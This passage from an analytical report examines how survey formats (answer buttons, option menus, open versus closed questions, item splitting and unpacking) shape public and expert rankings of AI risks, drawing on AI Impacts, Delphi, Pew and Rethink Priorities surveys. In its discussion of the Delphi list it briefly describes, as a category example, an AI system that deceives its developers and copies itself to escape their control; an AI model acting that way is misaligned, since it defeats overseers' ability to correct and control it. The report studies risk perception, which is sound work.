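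Before reading any argument, people who used buttons gave substantially lower probabilities than people who used other input types. Young suggests that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable, and Grace agrees. Across all input types, the mean was 24% and the median 11%.

Some of the gap may come from converting ranges into numbers. Grace and Young gave each button roughly the geometric mean of its range when they calculated the average change in people's answers. For the 5–25% button, that is √(5 × 25), or about 11%, whereas the midpoint is 15%. A person who would have typed 20% counts as 11% after pressing that button. If the comparison of first answers used the same conversion, answers given with buttons would look lower even if the buttons didn't affect anyone's thinking. Grace calls the poll "small and scrappy", and it had no careful error checking,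 so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

Buttons also affect rankings by creating ties, depending on where the boundaries between ranges fall. Someone who puts one risk at 6% and another at 24% has to press the same button for both, while someone who puts them at 4% and 6% has to press different buttons.

People who used a slider changed their answers more often, in both directions, after reading an argument. Grace thinks this is because it is hard to set a slider to the same number twice. If so, a person can easily give different scores to two risks they consider equally likely. In a large sample these errors should mostly cancel out, but they make small gaps between risks less reliable.

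People can also move their answers towards a number in the text. Of the eleven arguments, the one from expert opinion did worst at raising people's probabilities. Its wording included 5% as an example of the substantial credence experts put on extinction. A commenter on the write-up suggested that people had started well above 5% and moved towards it. Quoting an expert estimate for only one risk in a survey could therefore change how respondents rank the risks.

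### A menu with most of its room at the bottom

Two surveys of researchers who work on AI risk, both listed by AI Impacts, led to a dispute about longer lists of answer options. One drew 44 responses from about 117 people and simply asked for a probability. The other, a survey of existential risk scenarios, had 75 respondents and offered 33 options for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen options were below 10%, and only two were above 90%.

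The organiser of the smaller survey objected that having so many closely spaced options at the low end implied that low answers were normal. Someone who looked for a moderate answer in the middle of the list would choose 20%, not 50%.

The results are at least consistent with this objection. The median answer was 10% in the larger survey, which used the menu. In the smaller survey, the median was 30% for the chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what people intended. But someone who had helped run the larger survey replied that the questions weren't directly comparable, since only the smaller survey specified a cause. The respondents were different too, so it's unknown how much of the gap was due to the menu.

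Offering many low-percentage options also helps in ranking unlikely risks. A 0.1% risk is ten times as likely as a 0.01% risk, while a 99% risk is only a tenth more likely than a 90% risk, yet a menu in steps of 5% can't separate the first pair. The extra low options can prevent such ties, though they may also lower every estimate. A designer who cares about the order of the risks might reasonably accept lower estimates, as long as every risk has the same menu.

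### Spreading probability evenly

When respondents divide probability among several outcomes, the number of outcomes can affect the answer. Fox and Clemen call this partition dependence in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They propose that people start from an "ignorance prior", which gives every listed event an equal chance, and then adjust too little to reflect what they believe. In five studies, they found the bias for both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

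A question's wording can change how many outcomes people consider, even when it doesn't list them. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* describes an experiment in which researchers asked for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week. People seemed to think of two outcomes, and their answers leaned towards one half. When the researchers instead asked for the probability that the week's hottest day would be Sunday, people seemed to think of seven outcomes, and their answers leaned towards one seventh.

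*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models the judgment as a mixture of a person's real support for an event and an even split. In a simplified form:

$$\text{answer} = (1-w)\times\text{belief} + w\times\frac{1}{M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of outcomes and $w$ is the weight on the even split, from 0 (no influence) to 1 (the person divides the total equally).

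The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues used five levels of harm, so a panel with no knowledge of the risks that split its probability evenly would put 20% on "catastrophic". The study's highest average for that level was close to this, at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%).

The rest of the distribution suggests that the experts did more than split their points evenly. Dangerous capabilities had an expected severity of 3.49, compared with 3.0 under an even split. Among the levels short of catastrophe, the average was 3.08, compared with 2.5 under an even split. A pull towards 20% also can't by itself raise an average above 20%, although the confidence interval allows for a true average slightly below 20%.

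The lower figures are more doubtful, because the even split raises every belief below 20%. The 7% for competitive dynamics under pragmatic mitigations puts a rough limit on this effect. If the experts had thought such a catastrophe impossible, a 35% weight on the even split would have produced the 7%, so the average weight for that risk can't have been higher. With the same weight, a believed probability of 5% would become 0.65 × 5% + 0.35 × 20%, or about 10%. Saeri and colleagues report that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. They describe 10% as a reference point rather than an objective threshold, and warn that small changes in the definitions of harm could move individual risks across it. Changing the number of levels might also move risks across it.

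If the weight were equal for every risk, the order would survive. The even split would only squeeze the probabilities closer together, making a clear lead look like a near tie. Unequal knowledge is the greater problem for a ranking:

| | Belief | Weight on even split | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar risk | 12% | 10% | 12.8% |
| Unfamiliar risk | 6% | 60% | 14.4% |

The unfamiliar risk ranks first even though the respondent considers it half as likely. Above 20%, the effect reverses and unfamiliar risks rank lower. The Delphi study limited this problem by having experts score only risks within their own expertise. Some of it may remain, because fraud specialists can draw on many past cases, while nobody has seen a global catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

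AI Impacts' survey provides evidence against a strong effect among AI researchers. Its question on the long-run impact of advanced AI also offered five outcomes, but AI Impacts reports a median of only 5% for "extremely bad", a quarter of an even share. The median was again 5% on a separate question, which asked for the single probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. If respondents saw only two outcomes there, that it happens or that it doesn't, an even share would have been 50%. In the model, a weight above 10% on that even share would have pushed an answer past 5%, whatever the person believed. With five outcomes, a weight of 10% can raise an answer by at most two percentage points.

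These medians don't settle the question for the Delphi study, which reports means. If a quarter of a panel splits its points evenly across five levels and everyone else puts 2% on catastrophe, the median is 2% but the mean is 6.5%. An analyst could count how many Delphi experts gave 20 points to every level and recalculate the ranking without them. A new survey could randomly give some experts four levels and others six, while keeping the definition of catastrophe the same.

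Scenarios can have similar median probabilities even when each respondent thinks one is much more likely than the rest. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 75 researchers estimated the probability of each of five scenarios, including misuse and war, assuming that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred. The five medians were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. These are not far from the one-sixth that an even split would give each option. But the researchers disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and that alone can make the medians similar. If five people each give 80% to a different scenario and 5% to each of the others, every scenario has a median of 5%.

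## Choosing from a list and answering in one's own words

Most of the rankings described so far come from closed lists, where people only have to recognise a worrying risk, not recall one. Someone who has never considered AI-designed viruses may well tick them on a list but is unlikely to write them down unprompted. Unfamiliar risks therefore rank higher when people choose from a list than when they answer in their own words. Any risk the designer left off the list ranks lower, because respondents mostly keep to the options they see.

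Open answers favour whatever comes to mind easily, which tends to be familiar or recently in the news. Someone also has to sort the answers into categories before ranking them, and could put "robots", "computers" and "technology" into one category or three.

### The same question with and without a card

Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describe the classic experiment, in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what they would most prefer in a job. One group chose from a card with five options, and the other answered in their own words:

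| | Chosen from the card | Nearest category in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Important work, feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% ("stimulating work") |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| High income | 12.4% | Almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | Almost the same |
| Short hours | 3.0% | Somewhat lower |
| Satisfaction, liking the job | Not on the card | 17.0% |
| Pleasant or enjoyable work | Not on the card | 15.4% |
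| Work conditions | Not on the card | 14.9% |

Nearly 60% of the open answers fell outside the five options on the card, but only 1% of the people with the card gave an answer that wasn't on it. Some who chose "accomplishment" may simply have enjoyed their work and found no closer option.

The top category stayed first in the open version, but its lead shrank from 42 points to about four, and advancement fell from second place to near the bottom. The open version's first place also depended on how the answers were coded. Schuman and Presser coded "satisfaction" and "pleasant work" separately. Combining them gives 32.4%, which would have put enjoying the job well ahead of stimulating work.

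A poor choice of options could explain these results, so Schuman and Presser ran two more experiments with a new list based on the open answers. The new options still covered only 58% of what people wrote, and the open and closed versions gave different percentages for the categories they shared.

### What the British public thinks could end humanity

Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, used an open question to ask the British public to list three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It had hoped to include the question in a larger regular survey, but sorting that many written answers would have cost too much. Instead, it recruited about 1,500 adults in Great Britain between 31 July and 2 August 2024 through Prolific, an online platform for finding survey participants. After quality checks, 1,452 remained.

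GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, sorted the answers into 20 categories and then checked its own sorting, and the researchers went through the results by hand. They weighted the sample to match the adult population by age, gender, ethnicity, region, education and vote in the 2024 general election. Rethink Priorities compared the results with a 2023 poll by the polling company YouGov, in which people picked up to three threats from a list:

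| Threat | Named in own words, 2024 | Picked from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons of mass destruction | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

(YouGov's items were slightly narrower, such as "nuclear war" for the second row.)

AI ranks below the other four threats in both orders, which Rethink Priorities calls remarkably consistent, but climate change and nuclear war swap first and second place. The coding probably explains much of this, because the researchers put people who wrote "war" without mentioning nuclear weapons in a separate category. When they combined the two categories, 75% of people had named war or weapons of mass destruction, and 65% had named climate change or other environmental problems. Whether climate change or war ranks as the British public's greatest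 fear therefore depends on how the researchers chose to group the answers after collecting them.

AI ranked slightly lower when respondents answered in their own words. It tied for fifth with bees dying out in the YouGov poll. In the open answers it came seventh at best, because general war and natural disasters (10%) also finished ahead of it, though natural disasters' lead was too small to mean much.

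The change in AI's share is more striking than the change in its rank. AI's share was about half as large in the open survey as in YouGov's, even though almost everyone in the open survey gave three answers and most people in YouGov's, judging by its totals, picked two. The extra answer should make the open percentages higher, as they are for climate change, pandemics and cosmic events. If people gave three open answers and picked two from the list, AI accounted for roughly 3% of the open answers but 8.5% of the picks.

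Rethink Priorities offers two explanations, which it labels speculative. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, in which case seeing it on the list shows them that it is an acceptable answer. Only the first explanation implies that the list creates a new concern rather than revealing an existing one. Asking people afterwards whether they had thought of AI would help distinguish between the explanations.

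Limiting people to three answers creates another problem in both formats, because a threat can gain supporters simply when a more popular one loses them. Voters for Reform, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, although the party's manifesto hadn't raised the subject. They were also much less likely to name climate change, which Rethink Priorities suggests may have left them a free answer for a less obvious threat.

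When an earlier Rethink Priorities survey asked Americans directly how likely AI is to cause extinction by 2100, the median answer was around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. This is consistent with the low share of people who name AI unprompted, because someone can give AI a 15% chance of ending humanity and still consider three other threats more likely. The public's estimates can also be far lower when the question uses another format, as the "1 in X" experiment showed.

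These figures don't measure which risk *from* AI people consider worst. Someone who writes "AI" may be thinking of a system that escapes control, an engineered virus or an automated war, and the coders put all three in the same category.

### Answers that follow the news

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of threats to humanity, has asked Americans almost the same open question since December 2022. Its early surveys found that about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI among their top three causes of extinction, close to the British 9%. The American share rose to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in a later survey in 2026.

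The Observatory recruits about 300 people through Prolific for each survey, and counts "robots" and "computers" as AI but not "technology". With samples of that size, the latest ten-point rise has a 95% interval of about 3 to 17 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The 34% level is less certain than the trend because some participants contradicted themselves or didn't take the questions seriously, and the write-up warns against reading much into that figure alone. Otto's earlier post, *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, gives the same warning about that year's figure.

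The Observatory tentatively attributes the latest rise to faster AI progress and heavy media coverage of AI systems going rogue in the summer of 2026. If so, a ranking from open answers can change within months because of what people have been reading. The open question can't show whether they learned something that justifies more concern or whether AI just comes to mind more easily.

An experiment by the same organisation shows that a single article or video can lead people to name AI as an extinction risk or rank it higher. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants named the events they thought could cause human extinction, ranked them and estimated the chance that AI would do it within a century. They then read one article or watched one video about the danger and answered again. On average, 40% named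 AI for the first time or ranked it higher than before, and the most effective item had this effect on 64%.

The average probability participants gave for extinction from AI rose too, from 13.5% to 20.3%, so recent exposure doesn't only affect recall. The study also had no group that saw unrelated material, and people who have just watched a video about AI and extinction can guess which answer the researchers want. Still, participants gave the 13.5% average before they saw any of the material, when only about one in ten named AI unprompted.

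### What Americans write about AI itself

The largest recent set of open answers about AI's risks comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025. Pew asked the 57% who rated AI's risks to society as high or very high to explain the main reason in their own words. Of this group, 27% wrote that AI would erode human abilities and connections, for instance by making people lazy or less able to think critically, according to Pew's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025). The next most common reasons were harm to accurate information (18%), loss of control over AI (17%), and use for crime and other nefarious purposes (11%). Only 9% mentioned job losses, according to New Space Economy's *New Poll* (2025), an account of the same survey.

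In this report's terms, the most common answer is a structural risk. The others are harder to classify. One of the answers that Pew quotes under "control" is about governments regulating AI too slowly, so the 17% in that category can't be read as the share who fear misalignment. An answer about deepfakes could count as harm to information or as misuse. If the coders had combined those two categories, the total would have been between 18% and 29%, depending on how many answers mentioned both, and could have exceeded the leading category's 27%. The leading category already combines two concerns, weaker abilities and weaker relationships.

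Pew had asked about a ready-made list of concerns a year earlier. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, report how many American adults were extremely or very concerned about each item:

| Concern | Highly concerned, from a list | Gave it as a reason, in own words |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate information | 66% | 18% |
| Loss of human connection | 57% | 27%, combined with loss of abilities |
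| Job losses | 56% | 9% |

The levels for the list and the open question aren't comparable, because people can be highly concerned about every item on a list but will usually write down only one or two reasons. Also, only people who rated AI's risks as high were asked the open question. Comparing the risks within each format is more informative. Job losses came close to inaccurate information on the list but drew only half as many mentions as it did in the open answers.

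Misuse also ranked differently in the two formats. Roughly two-thirds of the AI experts in the same study were highly worried about AI being used to impersonate people, and McClain and colleagues found the public even more worried. That puts impersonation at or near the top of the public's list, whereas misuse came only fourth among the leading open answers. None of the listed concerns that they describe covers laziness or weaker thinking, which feature heavily in what people wrote a year later.

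Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) comes close to testing both formats on the same people. The respondents who gave open answers also rated a few specific harms. Half or more said that AI would make people worse at thinking creatively (53%) and at forming meaningful relationships (50%). If those questions came first, they gave respondents a ready answer to the open question. But Pew didn't offer them a list of AI's main risks. No published survey appears to have given one population both a list of AI risk sources and an open question about them, so the comparison between the two formats remains indirect.

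### Failures that people imagine and failures they read about

An experiment on everyday uses of AI comes closer to separating the risks people think of themselves from those they accept once they hear them. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 short scenarios for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, many of them adapted from reported incidents. Each scenario involved a fictional chatbot called Waso and illustrated one of 12 types of failure. In August 2025, they randomly assigned each of 960 Americans to one scenario in one of two versions. Some read only the use case, such as asking Waso for a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy, and had to write what could go wrong. Others also read what did go wrong (Waso suggested a cereal containing nuts) and rated how likely something similar was in real life. Both groups then described a possible consequence.

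When people answered in their own words, they mostly described bad output. Of the answers, 27.8% described poor or unsatisfactory responses and 26.7% described hallucination, meaning false statements that the system makes up. Few mentioned malicious use or the way developers collect and use data, although both are common in reported incidents. Hardly anyone mentioned developers' failure to make a system's limits clear.

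The failures that people rated most likely when they read about them differed from the ones that came to mind most often. Readers tended to give the highest ratings to failures caused by how people use AI. Everyone who read that students had used Waso to write essays they were supposed to write themselves called this very likely, while only one person said the same of Waso responding to a request for summaries with gibberish. Each version of a scenario had only about 20 readers.

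Li and colleagues did not quite test whether reading about a failure makes people take it more seriously, because they asked how likely the failures were, not how serious. The two groups also rated different events, since one rated failures it had come up with itself and the other rated the researchers' examples. In most scenarios, respondents had to picture themselves as the user, which makes it unnatural to think of a malicious user. The sample was also unusual, because 93% already used generative AI.

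Knowing about the failure made much less difference to the harms people named. In the recipe scenario, people thought of bodily injury whether or not they had read about the nuts. In a scenario about a trivia quiz, both groups thought of false beliefs spreading. People may therefore be better at foreseeing harms than how those harms would come about. This particularly weakens open questions about risk sources, because a respondent can correctly expect an injury or a false belief with no idea what would cause it.

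Before presenting the scenarios, Li and colleagues asked participants to explain their opinion of generative AI's impact. Among the negative effects they raised, job losses came up most often (12.8%), followed by environmental damage (11.6%) and loss of creativity or critical thinking (10.4%). In Pew's survey two months earlier, people mentioned weaker abilities and relationships far more often than jobs. Different samples and coding may explain some of this gap. The questions may also have contributed, because the wording of an open question affects which considerations people recall. Pew asked people who already saw high risks to justify that view, while Li and colleagues asked everyone for an opinion.

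### Experts with an empty box

Far fewer open answers from experts have been published. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in AI, mostly academics, and included an optional question on the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. Two of the printed answers concern the source of risk. One respondent thought corporations using AI unethically were a more pressing risk than evil AI destroying humanity. Another thought people wrongly expected catastrophe to come from rogue AI instead of "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", and gave fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons as examples.

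These answers show that some experts put misuse or structural risk ahead of misalignment, but not how many, because Field printed a selection without counts. Even a full count wouldn't rank the risks. The question was about misconceptions, so a respondent who agreed with the usual view of the worst risk had no reason to mention it.

The answers can also be hard to code. "AIs can be turned off if they behave badly" presumably states the misconception, while "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" looks more like the respondent's own opinion. A coder who misread either would record the opposite of what its writer believed. Field's closed questions avoid this problem. When he asked whether people can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, 35% agreed.

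Field based those closed questions on open-ended interviews that another researcher, Vael Gates, had conducted with AI experts. He transcribed 42 of them, used the language model Claude to extract the experts' main objections to worries about AI, and turned the top nine into statements to agree or disagree with. The list therefore reflects objections the experts raised themselves, but only those that came up in interviews about existential risk.

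McClain and colleagues also interviewed AI experts and report concerns about data privacy and misinformation among the themes. Both fit the experts' ratings of listed items, where 70% were highly concerned about inaccurate information and 60% about misuse of data. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because they give no counts for the interviews and may have had their own list in mind when choosing themes.

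Experts who are given a list may not think it covers the main dangers. In the survey of existential risk scenarios, "other scenarios" had a higher median than any listed scenario. An open question could have revealed what the respondents had in mind.

### What each format misses

Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, concluded from an experiment that open comments do, on balance, reflect people's important concerns, despite the usual objection that they measure what is on people's minds and not what they judge to be worst. This is a good reason to trust open answers about matters that people know from experience. It is less reassuring for AI risks that many respondents have never heard of, because they can't name those risks, however bad they would consider them after a minute's explanation.

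The weakness of a list is that its designer decides which concerns respondents can express. Saeri and colleagues drew their 24 risks from earlier frameworks, so a worry that researchers had neglected was unlikely to be included. How the designer splits, merges and orders the items can also affect the ranking. Respondents may also endorse a danger they had no opinion about until they read it on the list.

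Kalton and Schuman note indirect evidence that well-constructed closed questions sometimes classify people more accurately than open ones. In *Book review* (2011), which discusses Schuman and Presser's work, Effortmark points out that a short written answer can be vague and that coders can misinterpret it. Effortmark advises starting with open questions and testing a lot before settling on a list.

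Researchers studying AI risks could first collect open answers and build a list from them, adding some risks suggested by experts that the public is unlikely to think of. They could then randomly assign half of a new sample to choose from the list and the other half to answer in their own words, and sort the written answers into the list's categories. If they showed the list to the second half afterwards, they could also see who switched from their own answer to a listed one, and ask those people whether the listed risk was new to them.

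## How the list is divided and whether a cause is named

Anyone who builds a closed list has to decide where one risk ends and the next begins. That decision can determine which risk ranks first, even if no respondent's opinion changes.

### Splitting the vote

Suppose 100 people each choose the source of AI risk that worries them most. Sixty choose misuse and 40 choose misalignment. Another designer finds "misuse" too vague and replaces it with three items, and the same 60 people divide equally among them:

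| | Votes with two items | Votes with four items |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 60 | |
| Cyberattack | | 20 |
| Bioweapon | | 20 |
| Surveillance | | 20 |
| Misalignment | 40 | 40 |

Misalignment now has twice as many votes as any other item, although most people still fear misuse more, because the votes for misuse are divided among separate items. The same thing happens in elections when two similar candidates split their supporters and a third wins.

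Letting respondents pick their top three reduces the problem. If the 60 people pick all three kinds of misuse, each kind gets 60 picks and ranks above misalignment. This stops working when a source is split into more items than each person has picks. With six kinds of misuse, the same people's 180 picks, spread evenly, would give each item 30, and misalignment would lead again if its 40 supporters picked nothing else.

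Adding up top-three picks by source creates the opposite problem. With three misuse items and one misalignment item, the 60 people who fear misuse can pick it three times each, while the 40 who fear misalignment can pick it only once, so misuse would get 180 picks and misalignment 40. Counting, for each source, the people who picked at least one of its items avoids this and gives 60 and 40 again.

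Rating each risk separately avoids the vote split, since someone who is extremely concerned about cyberattacks can say the same about bioweapons. But each kind of misuse can still rank lower than misuse as a whole if people are estimating probabilities. Someone who gives misuse a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe and misalignment 6% might give each of the three kinds of misuse 3%, which would put misalignment first on the longer list.

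### Overlapping items in the Delphi list

The 24 risks in the Delphi study are unevenly divided among sources. Six come under socioeconomic and environmental harm and three under malicious use, while only one is specifically about misalignment.

The categories also overlap. In their notes on the study's design, Saeri and colleagues write that the list's creators meant the categories to be mutually exclusive, and that experts needed to rate clearly distinct risks. But in a footnote about dangerous capabilities, they write that the creators put each risk in its most relevant category without treating the categories as mutually exclusive. The definitions are more consistent with the footnote. An AI system that deceives its developers and copies itself to escape their control fits the definition of misalignment, which mentions systems using dangerous capabilities to gain power or spread. It also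 fits that of dangerous capabilities, which mentions misaligned systems.

The high rank of dangerous capabilities therefore does not show which source of risk the experts feared most. An expert who feared only terrorists could have given it the same high score as one who feared only runaway AI. To tell these views apart, the researchers would have to ask the experts to divide their probability among misuse, misalignment and failure.

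The list divides misinformation among three items: "false information"; "disinformation and influence", which also covers surveillance and censorship; and "loss of consensus reality", which covers personalised misinformation that leaves people without shared facts.

Splitting misinformation into two items may have kept it from ranking first among the experts' top concerns. Of the experts, 22.1% picked disinformation, 21.6% picked loss of consensus reality, and 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks. The share who picked at least one of the two misinformation items must lie between 22.1%, if everyone who picked loss of consensus reality also picked disinformation, and 43.7%, if nobody picked both. It exceeds 26.8% unless more than three-quarters of those who picked loss of consensus reality also picked disinformation, and it would be about 39% if the two choices were independent. A single misinformation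 item might have drawn slightly fewer experts than the two items combined, and some experts who had picked both might have used the extra pick on weapons and cyberattacks.

But merging weapons and cyberattacks with dangerous capabilities could put weapons back in first place, since between 26.8% and 48.4% of experts picked at least one of the two. Splitting items could change the order too. The weapons and cyberattacks item already covers malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. If it had been two items, perhaps neither would have beaten power centralization's 23.5%.

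Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their groupings may have hidden important distinctions, such as between a national weapons programme and a lone attacker with an off-the-shelf AI tool. They kept the categories broad because the experts already had to rate each risk's severity in two scenarios, then say who was vulnerable and who was responsible, and a longer list would have been too much work over three rounds.

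### Regrouping the scores by source

Sorting the main published figures by source gives this table, in which blanks mark figures that the researchers show only in charts:

| Source | Item | Picked as a top concern | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% | 21.0% |
| Misuse | Disinformation and influence | 22.1% | |
| Structural risk | Power centralization | 23.5% | 18.0% |
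| Structural risk | Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% | |
| Structural risk | Competitive dynamics | | 16.6% |
| Misalignment | AI pursuing its own goals | | About 17% |
| Accident | False information | | 12.8% |
| Several | Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% | 21.5% |

If each source is represented by its highest item, misuse ranks first in both columns. In the last column, though, misalignment would lead by half a percentage point if dangerous capabilities were counted as misalignment instead of left out. The order is also statistically uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization.

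Adding up the probabilities by source doesn't work, because the outcomes aren't mutually exclusive. The six probabilities in the table already total about 107%. Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't ask how likely at least one catastrophe was, and that catastrophes from different risks are probably correlated. If we take the averages at face value, the chance that at least one of several risks ends in catastrophe lies between the highest probability and the sum. For power centralization and competitive dynamics together, that range is 18.0% to 34.6%, so structural risk could be well ahead of misuse or slightly behind it.

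The severity scores can't be added either, since two risks that each score 3.49 would total 6.98 on a five-point scale. Averaging them doesn't give the severity of the combined source, because the source should be at least as dangerous as the worse of its two risks, and an average can be lower than that.

The top-three picks are the easiest to regroup. An analyst could use the public data to count how many experts picked at least one misuse item, at least one structural item and so on. The analyst would still have to decide how to classify dangerous capabilities, and sources with more items on the list would still have more chances of being picked.

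### Unpacking a risk

Dividing a risk can also make it seem more likely. People tend to judge death from "a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" to be more likely than death from "an accident", although the two descriptions mean the same thing. Naming the parts or causes of an event is called unpacking.

The psychologists Tversky and Koehler explained the effect in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description brings some amount of evidence to mind, which the theory calls its support. The judged probability that A rather than B is true is A's share of the total support:

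$$P(A,B)=\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

Here $s(A)$ and $s(B)$ are the support for the descriptions of A and B. A description that names its parts usually brings more evidence to mind, so it has more support.

Suppose an AI catastrophe has happened, the only possible sources are misuse and misalignment, and each word has a support of 3. Each source then gets a probability of 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. If the designer replaces "misuse" with "cyberattacks, bioweapons, surveillance or any other misuse", its support might rise to 4.5. Misuse would then get 4.5 ÷ 7.5, or 60%, and misalignment would fall to 40%, although nobody has learned anything about either. The experiments in *Support Theory* confirmed that people judge an event more probable when it is unpacked this way and less probable when the alternative is.

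Vote splitting can lower a risk source's rank, while unpacking can raise it. Listing cyberattacks, bioweapons and surveillance as separate items can keep misuse from ranking first when respondents choose only one. Naming all three within a single misuse item may make misuse seem more likely. Unpacking differs from partition dependence because it can change an answer without changing the number of categories.

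The theory also predicts that when people judge three or more possibilities separately, their probabilities will tend to total more than 100%, and that with only two possibilities, the total will be exactly 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found exceptions to the second prediction, with totals both above and below 100%. A researcher who asks only about misalignment therefore can't safely subtract the answer from 100% to infer what people would have said about all other sources.

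The Delphi study unpacks some definitions much more than others. Its definition of dangerous capabilities names eight kinds of capability, including deception, cyber-offence and self-proliferation, and three ways they could lead to mass harm. The definition of "lack of capability or robustness", the item closest to a pure accident, mainly describes systems that fail to perform reliably and names no particular failure. Support theory suggests that this difference favoured dangerous capabilities. But all the experts saw the same definitions, so the study can't show how large the effect was, and experts may have had good reasons to consider dangerous capabilities worse.

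### Three questions about extinction

AI Impacts' 2023 survey included an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of naming a cause. It asked about the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and Grace and colleagues report that each researcher got one of three versions at random:

| What causes it | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
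|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2% |

Losing control of AI is one of several ways AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high, and the mean was 3.2 percentage points higher.

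The published standard deviations show whether chance could explain the difference in means. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{23^2}{1321}+\frac{26^2}{661}}\approx 1.19$$

percentage points. The observed difference is about 2.7 times as large. If the wording made no difference, a gap of at least this size would appear less than 1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 5.5 points, so the effect is probably real but could be small.

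AI Impacts had seen the same pattern in 2022, when the means were 15.7% for AI advances (149 answers) and 20.5% for inability to control AI (162 answers). That gap was larger, but the samples were so small that chance could explain it. The medians were again 5% and 10%. AI Impacts called this result weird in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* and suggested that it might have arisen only because different people answered each question and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

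This explains the medians well. In 2023, 51.4% of respondents to one version answered 10% or more. That must have been the version about control, because the other two had medians of 5%. If about ten of its 661 respondents had answered below 10% instead, its median would have dropped below 10% too. So the doubling of the median makes the effect look much larger than it was. But closeness to a round number can't explain the difference in means.

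Respondents may also have understood the questions differently. Some may have read the second version as asking how likely extinction would be *if* humans were unable to control AI, a probability that can sensibly be higher. Others may have taken "AI advances" to mean only what the technology does by itself, which leaves out failures of human oversight. On either reading, the second event isn't part of the first, so the answers don't conflict.

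If respondents understood the questions as intended, naming the cause probably made extinction easier to imagine. Support theory usually predicts that the probabilities people give to the parts of an event will add up to more than the probability they give to the whole. Here one part alone got a higher probability than the whole, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. No individual necessarily made this error, because nobody saw both versions. AI Impacts could ask the same people both questions, but many would probably notice the connection and adjust their answers.

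Narrowing a question doesn't always raise the answer. Adding "within the next 100 years" lowered the mean by 1.8 points. This is the logically correct direction, though chance could explain a difference of that size. Unlike naming a cause, adding a deadline doesn't give respondents a new way to picture extinction happening.

Spelling out the alternatives to disaster may lower the probability that respondents give to disaster. The survey's question on the long-run impact of advanced AI listed five outcomes: extremely good, good on balance, neutral, bad on balance and extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the last. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9.0%. A separate question, on whether AI advances would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, had a mean of 16.2%, although "extremely bad" is about as broad an outcome, if not broader. Support theory predicts a gap in this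 direction because the five-outcome question spells out the alternatives. But AI Impacts used the same kind of question in 2022, when the corresponding means were much closer, at 14% and 15.7%, so the wording alone can't explain the larger gap in 2023.

None of the three extinction questions named misuse, so they can't rank the sources of risk. The high answer to the second version doesn't show that researchers fear misalignment more than misuse, because a version about "people deliberately using AI" might have produced an answer as high or higher. To compare the two causes, AI Impacts would need to randomly assign respondents to such a version or the one about control. It would also need to describe both causes in similar detail, since extra detail could raise the answer for one more than the other.

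Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took the survey, later objected that it emphasised human extinction without saying how it would happen. His description fits the first and third versions, which leave respondents to think of a mechanism themselves. But specifying a mechanism could also change the answer, so a more concrete question wouldn't necessarily give a more accurate estimate.

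### Five scenarios and "other"

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett compared several causes directly in their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In August 2020, they asked AI safety and governance researchers to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of these scenarios was to have been the cause:

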